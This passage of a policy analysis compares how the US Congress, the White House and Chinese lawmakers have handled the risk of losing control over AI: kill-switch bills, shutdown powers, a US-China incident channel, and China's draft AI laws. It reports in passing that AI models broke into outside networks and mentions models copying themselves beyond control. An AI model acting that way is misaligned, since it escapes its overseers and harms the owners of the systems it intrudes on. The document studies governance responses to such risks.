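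The bills also assign the work to different departments. Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security, and Obernolte and Trahan chose Commerce. Members care about the choice because a committee gains influence when the department it oversees gains powers. The choices also reflect a disagreement about secrecy. Trahan said she preferred Commerce because the public could see the work there, whereas elsewhere it would be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

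*Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported that Ben Ray Luján, a Democratic senator, proposed a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy. House Democrats also considered a select committee, with the power to compel evidence. But LaCasse points out that its backers would have to win over colleagues on the committees that already oversee AI. Unless its chamber gave it the right to write bills, a select committee could investigate an incident but would depend on the existing committees to draft a law.

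Congress also had little time. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that the House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would last until after the election, and that some House Democrats had asked Johnson to delay it until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. Senator John Kennedy, who in 2023 had asked about a "berserk wing" of the AI community, planned to seek unanimous consent for his own kill-switch bill, under which companies, not the government, would control the switch. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that any other AI bill "would be impossible" before the election, and probably also during the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

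The calendar explains why nothing passed in September better than it explains why nothing passed in the three years before. By then, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had gone almost a year without a vote. The approaching election may also have weakened the incentive to compromise, because Democrats who expected to win in November could hope for a stronger bill in January and had less reason to accept preemption before then. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that industry leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress by early October.

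### What the companies wanted

The dispute was mostly over what a law should contain, and the leading developers were not simply lobbying against one. On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements, and the company emailed congressional offices urging them to act. The Washington Examiner reported that other parts of the industry objected to the House draft, particularly to its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements.

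On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had written and been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and would override some state laws. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that part.

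The court requirement is the most important difference for loss of control. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model before the developer got a hearing. Anthropic's draft would make officials persuade a judge first. This would protect a company from an administration that used a safety power to punish it, which is a serious concern when one official can shut down a product. But it could also delay a suspension by hours or days while a model was copying itself to other computers. A short emergency order with quick court review would deal with both problems better than either proposal.

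Anthropic may have directly influenced the Senate talks. In late October Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, reported that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had come close to proposing a bill, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. According to Newsquawk's summary of the report, *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, Anthropic wanted a stricter rule that would make companies publicly disclose their systems' risks, but objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek or issue injunctions, which are orders that could stop a model.

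The report relies on unnamed sources and can't show that Anthropic alone was responsible. The talks had already stalled once in September because the senators disagreed with each other. Even so, if the account is right, the senators could not settle who can order a developer to stop after it has lost control of its AI, which is the most important question in that situation.

### After the November election

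Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Senate Democrats are already debating how to set up AI guardrails quickly, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026).

AI has become an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, wants to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make them liable for the harm their products cause. He would also set up a joint House and Senate committee. In *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026), he said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI, and he proposed changing its procedures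 so that bills opposed by powerful companies could not stall indefinitely.

On 19 November Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to both candidates asking for a plan for their first day. He proposed a select committee on AI, support for outside evaluators, and rules on cyber and biological risks. He also asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, to stop systems from advancing "beyond our ability to control them". Coxon had warned of the same danger in September. Hickenlooper didn't say how much help from AI a developer could still use under a ban. Since AI already writes much of the leading companies' code, whether a ban changed anything would depend on that limit.

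The election removes some obstacles. Johnson will no longer control the House floor, and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, which would normally pass to Cantwell. House Democrats could also create the select committee they discussed before the election, an idea their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to.

Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but even then they would need four Republican votes to close debate, unless they change the rules. Trump could also veto a bill, and Democrats alone could not override him. Republicans will keep asking for preemption, so Democrats may have to offer some of it to win votes, in return for duties strong enough to satisfy the groups that wrote to the Senate in September.

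By early December 2026, no fiscal 2027 defence bill imposing safety duties on frontier developers had become law. The outgoing Congress could still attach a measure to that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) before its term ends in early January. But a few senators might be enough to block it, since in 2024 a few kept much milder AI bills out of must-pass legislation.

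## Is Congress ahead of the White House on loss of control?

In October 2023 the White House referred to AI evading human control in an official order, almost two years before Hawley and Blumenthal defined loss of control in a bill. The order also required developers to report on their largest models when Congress had required nothing of them. President Trump cancelled it in January 2025. Since then, some members of Congress have gone much further than the president in describing the danger and drafting powers to deal with it. The executive has tested models and negotiated with China, which Congress cannot readily do itself.

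### Orders and plans, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 defined the models of most concern partly by whether they could evade human control or oversight through deception. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers of the most powerful models report their training activities and safety test results to the government.

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed his own, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. Agencies had to review what they had done under Biden's order and drop whatever conflicted with the new policy. Trump did not replace the reporting duty he had removed.

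President Trump's advisers published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It also recommends that the government test frontier models for national security risks and prepare to respond to AI incidents.

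The plan treats control mostly as an engineering problem that stands in the way of using AI. It gives agencies work and places no safety duties on developers. The orders Trump signed alongside it concerned data-centre permits, AI exports and ideological bias in models that the government buys. His December 2025 order targeted state AI laws.

### Testing, and the response to Mythos

The executive branch's clearest advantage over Congress is that it has people who test models. CAISI began in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which are mainly risks of misuse.

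One CAISI evaluation came closer to the question of control. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. But an outsider taking over an agent is different from a model pursuing a goal of its own. CAISI also can't delay a release, whatever it finds, because developers take part voluntarily.

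The administration became more open to regulating AI in spring 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to cybersecurity to release publicly. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) recounts that members of an administration opposed to constraints on AI companies began to think some regulation might be prudent. This led to an executive order providing for 30 days of voluntary government oversight before a model is deployed.

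That was a real shift from 2025, though a company could presumably decline to take part. Romney's and Warner's bills instead called for compulsory checks before release. A president would need a statute to make this kind of review compulsory.

Hacking seems to have alarmed officials more than the possibility of a model escaping. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), thought Mythos had also increased worries in Washington and Beijing about loss of control. In the same forum, Lizzi Lee, also of the Asia Society, said Mythos had contributed to the momentum behind the AI talks with China.

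### The response to the summer incidents

The White House reacted cautiously when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. On 23 July, an official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. Before the disclosure, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release.

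The later disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google did not lead to binding federal rules either. The joint commitment that Trump signed with technology executives in September was voluntary, and so was the testing that Hawley wanted to formalize.

### The talks with China

The president conducts foreign policy, so Congress took no part in the year's most important exchanges on controlling AI. The two governments had little earlier work to build on. Their officials had met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and those talks did not continue after the US administration changed. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, calls this affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

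#### Beijing, May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry then announced that the two presidents had held a constructive exchange on AI and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, 2026). The White House's list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI. About a week after the visit, the United States had still not issued a matching statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

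Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted talks on AI protocols among the visit's three most important achievements. He said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is a problem of misuse. Some Chinese scholars wanted a wider agenda. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University included loss of control over AI agents among the risks for the two countries to assess. His colleague Xiao Qian warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.

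Neither scholar spoke for the Chinese government, but Xiao's warning became much less theoretical two months later, after American models broke into outside networks that summer. If one of them had broken into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would have had little reason to believe that Washington had not ordered it.

#### Washington, September

Bessent had expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about four months. In June, before they began, the official in charge of these safety talks told an audience that China getting ahead was America's biggest risk on AI, thus ranking it above the risks he was to negotiate about (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

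The US and Chinese teams met on the weekend before Xi's state visit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on a channel for AI incidents. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged that AI stay under human control at the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs.

This time both governments put the results in writing, and the two texts largely agree. Both provide for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House also announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" and records no agreement on the name.

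Neither text explains what counts as an incident or what one government would have to tell the other. Kratsios added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

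The channel has a weakness at the American end too. Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows of, and no federal law written for frontier developers requires them to report a loss of control. Either Moran's reporting bill or the FRONTIER Act would require it. The channel is the White House's most useful diplomatic result on loss of control, but it depends partly on a law that Congress hasn't passed.

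#### Shenzhen, November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These remarks came much closer to the subject of loss of control than his comments in May.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's view, not as something Trump accepted, and doesn't mention military AI or an exchange of testing methods. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump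 warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, describes the outcome as an agreement on guardrails but doesn't specify any.

Bessent made the most specific claim after he got home, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government included this in a written statement after the talks. Bessent's wording also varied. He once applied the rule to "any military decisions" and once only to the launch of a major military operation, which would exclude much of what armed drones do. A week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen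 (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The Lima statement of 2024 was narrower, but both governments affirmed it, and Congress wrote a similar principle into the defence bill the following month. Congress would find it hard to do the same with an agreement that has no text. Trump and Xi may agree on more when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

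### Could a president stop a model today?

Trump was partly right when he claimed in September that the government already has "tremendous" power over AI companies. But Congress wrote none of the relevant emergency laws with a runaway model in mind, and all of them are poorly suited to dealing with one.

The Defense Production Act lets a president demand information from companies, as Biden did, and direct materials, services and facilities towards national defence. A president might try to use it to take computing capacity away from a model. The developer would reply that shutting down a model falls outside the act's purpose, which is to get things made.

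The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, and the president can act only on property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Act could be used against a Chinese model, but hardly against an American company's model misbehaving in an American data centre.

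Section 706 of the Communications Act is the broadest of the three. It lets a president close or take over facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one. Cutting a data centre's connections might keep a model from spreading, but a laboratory accident in peacetime would not normally allow a president to use this power.

Ordinary law also has gaps. Export controls can stop a developer from supplying a model abroad but not from running it at home. The main federal hacking statute targets people who intentionally break into computers, and a developer whose model did so unprompted may not have intended it.

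A company that fought a shutdown order could cite the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Most companies would probably comply with an urgent request from the White House, and a lawsuit might come too late to matter in the first hours, so a president has a fair chance of stopping a model if its developer is willing. But the president's legal power is doubtful if the developer refuses, which is when it would be needed. The FRONTIER Act would replace this uncertainty with a defined power and largely limit the president to using it.

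### The four tests applied

The answer depends on whether "Congress" means its individual members or the body that enacts laws.

| Test | Individual members | Congress as a body | President and agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the risk? | Hearings from May 2023; a bill defining loss of control, September 2025 | Accidents with AI, in a December 2022 law; human control of nuclear weapons, December 2024 | Biden's order, October 2023, revoked January 2025; Bessent on human command, November 2026 |
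| Who orders it studied? | Bills from 2023 onwards | Assessment of catastrophic risks, December 2022; Pentagon committee on advanced AI, December 2025 | Biden's order, October 2023; AI Action Plan, July 2025; CAISI's testing |
| Who imposes binding duties? | Bills from December 2024, none enacted | No one | Reporting duty from October 2023 to January 2025; none since |
| Who creates a power to stop a system? | Bills of December 2024 and July 2026, none enacted | No one | No one; existing emergency powers are doubtful |

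Members of Congress and their witnesses were publicly discussing self-copying models and kill switches before Biden signed his order, so they arguably raised the subject first. Biden's order was the first of these federal texts to describe a model evading human control. Congress as a body was ahead only on study, having ordered the assessment in 2022.

There is a strong argument that members of Congress have been ahead since January 2025. They have worked through questions that the administration has left open, such as what counts as an incident, how quickly a company must report one, who may order a shutdown and how long the order lasts. Mark Beall made the case for a narrow dialogue with China to a House committee eleven months before Trump and Xi agreed to hold one. The officials negotiating with Beijing have also had to explain away a president's statement that the danger is a hoax, which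 no sponsor of these bills has had to do.

The executive branch is ahead of Congress as an institution, though its achievements are modest. Government testers have had access to unreleased models, and Bessent's team has obtained a written agreement on an incident channel from the only other country with comparable developers. Congress has no staff who can test a frontier model. It has also never voted on a general definition of loss of control, and a bill with two sponsors commits only those two members.

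The White House's lead is also fragile. Biden's reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months before Trump ended it by signing an order. The next president could cancel the order that followed Mythos in the same way, and developers could stop taking part in CAISI's tests.

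## What happened to China's plan for a comprehensive AI law?

China has not yet published a draft of its comprehensive AI law, whereas Congress has many competing AI bills. The State Council listed a draft AI law among its bills in preparation in 2023 and 2024, left it out in 2025 and returned to the idea in 2026. Outsiders follow the project mainly through short phrases in the annual legislative plans, and analysts have inferred a lot from small changes in wording.

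### What the plans say

| Year | State Council | NPC Standing Committee |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 人工智能法草案 ("draft AI Law"), in preparation | Five-year plan: 推进科技创新和人工智能健康发展 ("advance scientific and technological innovation and the healthy development of AI"), with no titled bill |
| 2024 | "Draft AI Law" again, in preparation | Research on legislation for "the healthy development of AI", with no titled bill |
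| 2025 | 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作 ("advance legislative work for the healthy development of AI"), with no titled bill | 人工智能健康发展等方面的立法项目 ("legislative projects in areas such as the healthy development of AI"), preparatory |
| 2026 | "Accelerate comprehensive AI legislation" | Same phrase and same grade as in 2025 |

The State Council (2023) released its 2023 legislative plan on 6 June. The annex, the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), lists 17 bills as 拟提请, meaning that the State Council intended to submit them to the NPC Standing Committee, and names the agency drafting each one. The AI law was among another 34 bills listed as 预备提请, meaning in preparation for submission, which have no named drafter.

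So the cabinet had not promised to submit an AI law that year. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) nevertheless reported two days later that a draft would go to the Standing Committee in 2023. Global Times is a state newspaper, so foreign readers had some reason to expect a law soon.

The Standing Committee was more guarded. None of the bills listed by title in its five-year plan, released that September, is an AI law. AI appears only in a paragraph at the end of Category I, the highest grade. Under that paragraph, the Standing Committee will schedule new laws on AI and certain other areas "at the appropriate time" (适时安排审议), in NPC Observer's translation, if carrying out the Party's decisions requires them. NPC Observer (2023) took this to mean that an AI law would get the same priority as a Category I bill if one were needed, but that one was not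 guaranteed. AI still ranked higher than in the previous five-year plan, which had put it in Category III, the lowest grade.

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee both published their 2024 legislative plans in May of that year. According to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the State Council was again preparing the draft AI law. The Standing Committee's plan listed 23 preparatory projects by title and called for research on several untitled subjects, including the healthy development of AI. NPC Observer (2024) expects that the titled projects will most likely pass eventually, but makes no such prediction for the untitled ones.

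The AI law's title disappeared from the cabinet's plan in 2025. The State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025) has one sentence on advancing legislative work for AI's healthy development, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture. The plan names 16 bills for submission and 25 in preparation, none of them an AI law. Other slow-moving bills, such as the telecommunications law, kept their titles, so a change of format can't explain the omission. But the State Council published only an abridged text, so the full plan may contain more.

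The NPC Standing Committee's wording on AI barely changed in its 2025 legislative work plan, *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025). The plan again lists AI as a subject for preparatory work, without naming a specific law. The responsible bodies are to get on with research and drafting (抓紧开展调研和起草工作), and the Standing Committee will schedule a review as circumstances allow.

### Did Beijing deprioritise the law?

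It is reasonable to say that the State Council deprioritised a comprehensive AI law, since its plan went from naming a draft law to stating only a general intention to legislate on AI. That description fits the Standing Committee poorly, because it had never named an AI law and gave AI about the same priority as before.

The word also overstates how much of a priority the law had been, since in 2023 it was one of 34 bills in the lower of two groups. The government kept calling for AI legislation in general. AI Safety in China (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, noted that a State Council white paper on national security called for faster AI-related legislation in May 2025, the month of the new plan. Concordia AI thought the plans showed no rush to pass an AI law but kept the subject on the agenda. The cabinet seems to have stepped back from one law rather than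 lost interest in legislating on AI.

#### Why the cabinet may have stepped back

The published plan gives no reason for the change, so the explanations rest on what officials and scholars have said elsewhere.

The best-supported explanation is fear of slowing the industry. In July 2024 Wang Hongyu, who directed the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, gave a speech on the future AI law at an internet law conference in Beijing. According to Geopolitechs, Wang warned against exaggerating the risks of AI, said that pursuing safety too hard could make China lose its competitive position, and called "not developing" the greatest insecurity (不发展就是最大的不安全). Wang also cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of self-propelled vehicles, as an example of how law can hold back a young industry.

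Geopolitechs argues that the Commission must have approved the speech, so it reflects more than one official's opinion. The speech explains the 2025 plan less well, because Wang spoke ten months earlier, when the draft law was still on the cabinet's list, and was discussing how to write an AI law, not whether to drop it.

The speech also suggests which risks the legislature's staff had in mind. Geopolitechs's list of challenges from the speech covers intellectual property, liability, network and data security, and ethics, but not loss of control.

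Wang also preferred small, targeted rules and wanted officials to start by interpreting existing laws, for instance on whether developers may train models on copyrighted work. Local governments or the State Council could make rules for particular uses, as they had for connected cars. Where a gap was urgent, the legislature could amend an existing law or pass a "small, fast and nimble" one (小快灵). In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Concordia AI researcher Ng took the speech as a sign that policymakers might prefer this gradual route to immediate national legislation.

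The gradual route lets officials correct a narrow rule quickly if it turns out badly, and try it in one city before applying it everywhere. But it works best for harms that some law or ministry already covers. Assisted driving can go into the traffic law, but a general-purpose model that copies itself to another company's servers has no equally obvious place. A legislature that only amends existing laws could therefore easily leave loss of control until last.

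The evidence is thinnest for the third explanation, that China's jurists couldn't agree. By 2024 two groups of scholars had published rival drafts of an AI law, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) links to its October 2026 report on another draft, from Zhejiang University. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a difficult problem worldwide and that lawmakers had to balance regulation and protection. Scholars may publish competing drafts because they disagree or because they hope to influence a law that everyone expects, so none of this proves a deadlock.

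Several prominent scholars seem to agree with Wang on timing. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University support targeted rules now and a comprehensive law once conditions are in place. Their priorities for the next three to five years include the supply of data and computing power, algorithm registration, liability and international cooperation.

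#### Zhang Linghan's reply

Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led work on one of the scholars' drafts, rejected the idea that the law had stalled. AI Safety in China summarises two essays she published in *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily* after the 2025 plans came out. Zhang argued that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints and that AI affects too many areas of law for one statute to cover. She read the new phrase as a move towards updating the whole system. In her account, the government would first add AI provisions to laws it was already revising, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law, and issue small targeted rules. A comprehensive law would come later.

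Zhang had an interest in the law's survival, since she had written a version of it, but her account has held up fairly well. The legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law later in 2025, traffic regulation was on the Standing Committee's agenda by August 2026, and the cabinet has returned to comprehensive legislation. However, her argument sets no deadline. Almost any delay is compatible with an approach that is "evolving", so by that standard it would be hard to say when a law had stalled.

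### The revival in 2026

The first signs in 2026 were modest. On 9 March, in *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026), Standing Committee chair Zhao Leji told the full NPC that the committee would "strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors" (加强人工智能等领域立法研究). His position made the statement authoritative, but he promised only research. The previous year's report had also promised more research on legislation for AI, the digital economy and big data, according to China Daily. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) noted that AI now had its own sentence, a small difference from the year before.

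Three days later the justice minister, He Rong, went slightly further. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports a pledge to "accelerate research on legislation" for AI and the low-altitude economy (businesses such as drone delivery). The minister promised airspace management regulations within the year but gave no date for AI. AI Safety in China translates the pledge as accelerating "research and legislation", which sounds closer to a law, but Caixin's Chinese wording, 加快研究人工智能等领域立法, supports Xinhua's more cautious version.

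The clearer change came in May, when the State Council's plan for 2026 called for comprehensive AI legislation. According to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), the council intends to accelerate this work, along with legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and the main uses of AI. On 27 May Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, used a similar phrase, 加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法, or "accelerate research on and advance comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI" (reported for the state broadcaster by Ji, *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*, 2026).

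The word "comprehensive" (综合性) matters because any collection of small rules would have fit the 2025 phrase. But the AI law does not seem to have regained the place it had in 2023. According to MLex's summary, the cabinet is preparing to submit a draft law on cybercrime, but on AI the summary mentions only accelerating legislation, not a draft. Xinhua's account of the priorities in both 2026 plans did not mention AI. The NPC Standing Committee kept its 2025 wording, which appears among subjects listed without bill titles, including online abuse and support for agriculture.

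The strongest statement so far came on 3 November from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Caixin reported that Wang said China would accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation (加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法). This would form the "four beams and eight pillars" (四梁八柱) of China's AI rules, a reference to the supports of a traditional building. At the same time, the government would work on laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, and on safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system.

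Wang left out the word "research" (研究), which He and Wu had both used. This may mean that the work has moved on to drafting, or it may mean very little, because the three officials belong to two ministries and Wang's agency is not known to be drafting the law.

#### Why the idea came back

The revival began before the events that alarmed Washington in 2026. The justice minister made the pledge in March, Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and American models broke into outside networks that summer. Those events and Xi's July speech on loss of control may have added urgency by November, but Wang doesn't mention them in the reported remarks.

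China's planning cycle probably had more to do with it. The five-year economic and social plan that began in 2026 has much more on AI safety and governance than the previous one, according to AI Safety in China. It calls for better AI laws, risk management throughout a system's life, early warning and emergency response. Ministries take their priorities from these plans, and Wang was speaking at one of a series of press conferences about the new plan.

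The targeted rules may also have created a need for a higher-level law. Wang Ruomeng tied the new legislation to a systematic review of China's experience in governing AI. Zhi and Dai want the legislature eventually to write into law the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment that now exist only at the administrative level, because this would give the rules more authority and make them easier to enforce. This fits the sequence Zhang described in 2025 and suggests that a first AI law could consist largely of rules companies already follow.

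It is unclear whether the law would deal with loss of control. "Healthy development" (健康发展), a phrase that appears in nearly all the plans, could cover almost any aim, from cheaper computing power to safer models. Emergency response and safety standards are more closely related to loss of control, but an emergency could be a wave of deepfakes or a model that nobody can stop. On the four tests, the plans order work on AI legislation but do not name the risk or order anyone to study it.

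### How well do the plans predict laws?

Being listed in a legislative plan makes a law more likely but gives little indication of when it will come. NPC Observer found that the two previous congresses reviewed bills for about 75% of the Category I projects in their five-year plans and 25% of those in Category II, though they did not necessarily pass them.

Of the 34 bills at the AI law's grade on the cabinet's 2023 list, at least eight had become law by the end of March 2026, according to Zhao's report and the Standing Committee's 2026 plan. They include the laws on national parks, hazardous chemicals and national development planning. Nine others, including the telecommunications and consumption tax laws, were still preparatory projects in the 2026 plan. Some bills at the higher grade were also slow. The social assistance law was one of the 17 higher-grade bills that the cabinet meant to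 submit in 2023, and the Standing Committee still listed it for further review in 2026.

Official support and a finished draft don't guarantee that a law will pass either. In 2014 the Party's Central Committee called for a law to promote cultural industries, and the public could comment on two drafts in 2019. But the Standing Committee moved the law down from Category I to Category II in its 2023 plan.

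Bills can also return after being left out of a plan, or advance sooner than planned. The 2023 five-year plan omitted a law on activities in Antarctica, yet the Standing Committee was reviewing one by 2026. NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) previewed a session that August with ten bills, whose main subjects included the legal profession and defence mobilisation. The plan published in May had listed a revision of the Lawyers Law as only preparatory and had not named the defence mobilisation law. An AI bill could therefore reach the agenda in a year when the plan doesn't schedule one, if the Party wanted it there.

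The NPC can also pass laws on subjects that its five-year plan mentions without giving a law's title. The previous plan had a similar closing paragraph that covered defence and national security, and the NPC later passed a fair number of laws in both areas. AI's place in the current paragraph is therefore a better sign than the lack of a title suggests. But the Party had evidently decided it wanted those security laws, while its officials have spent three years changing how they describe the AI law.

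### What is still missing

By early December 2026 the government had not published an official draft of the law, and the Standing Committee had not held a first reading. Neither had announced a date for the reading, and the published plans did not name an agency to write the draft. Without a published text, nobody outside the government can tell whether the law would impose duties on developers of frontier models or let an official stop them.

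The current Standing Committee's term ends in early 2028. At the usual pace, an AI law would need its first reading by about the summer of 2027, and preferably by the start of that year, to pass within the term. That is possible only if the cabinet finishes a draft quickly. Geopolitechs predicted in July 2024 that China would not enact an AI law for at least two or three years, and two years have already passed.

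A bill that had reached the Standing Committee would survive missing the deadline. Of the 15 bills pending when the last term ended, 14 went into the next five-year plan as Category I projects. An AI law that was still only an idea would not have that protection.

The next evidence about the AI law will probably be the Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2027. Beginning with the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (2024), the Council of Chairpersons approved each of the last three annual plans in principle in December and revised it in April. The plans have usually become public in May. If the 2027 plan lists the AI law by title and schedules it for first review (初次审议), that would be a much firmer commitment than another promise to accelerate work on it.

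## What do the Chinese draft AI laws say about loss of control?

The Chinese government has not published a draft AI law, so the best guides to what one might contain are three drafts by legal scholars. All three call for some human supervision or control, but they mostly regulate risky uses of AI. The boldest idea about loss of control, giving the cabinet power to halt a dangerous system, comes from a separate 2025 essay by one of the drafters.

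### Who wrote the drafts

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), leads the oldest project, the Model Artificial Intelligence Law. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) attributes version 1.0, from August 2023, to a CASS research project. Version 2.0 followed in April 2024 and version 3.0 in March 2025. Government advisers on AI legislation helped draft version 2.0, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), so officials probably know the text well. AI Safety in China calls version 3.0 influential but notes that it is not a government draft.

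Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law led the rival draft of March 2024. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* as a draft for suggestions from scholars. Five of Zhang's six co-drafters teach at other universities. The sixth, Cheng Ying, is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

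Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes released the newest draft on 24 September 2026, according to Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). The team visited more than 20 companies, consulted ministries and cut the text from 174 articles to 99. Scholars quoted in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. A regulator would most naturally use those pre-launch procedures to check whether people can control a system.

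None of these groups can submit a bill to the NPC. A ministry could copy their clauses into an official draft or ignore them.

### Which systems would face the strictest rules?

*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, would require a licence for high-risk activities on a "negative list", combined with a registry. Licensing suits the risk of losing control better than penalties after an accident, because an official has to decide whether to allow an activity before it starts. A summary of DigiChina's forum on version 1.0 mentions permits for certain development activities, so licensing could in principle apply to a model before its release. How much this would help depends on which activities are on the list.

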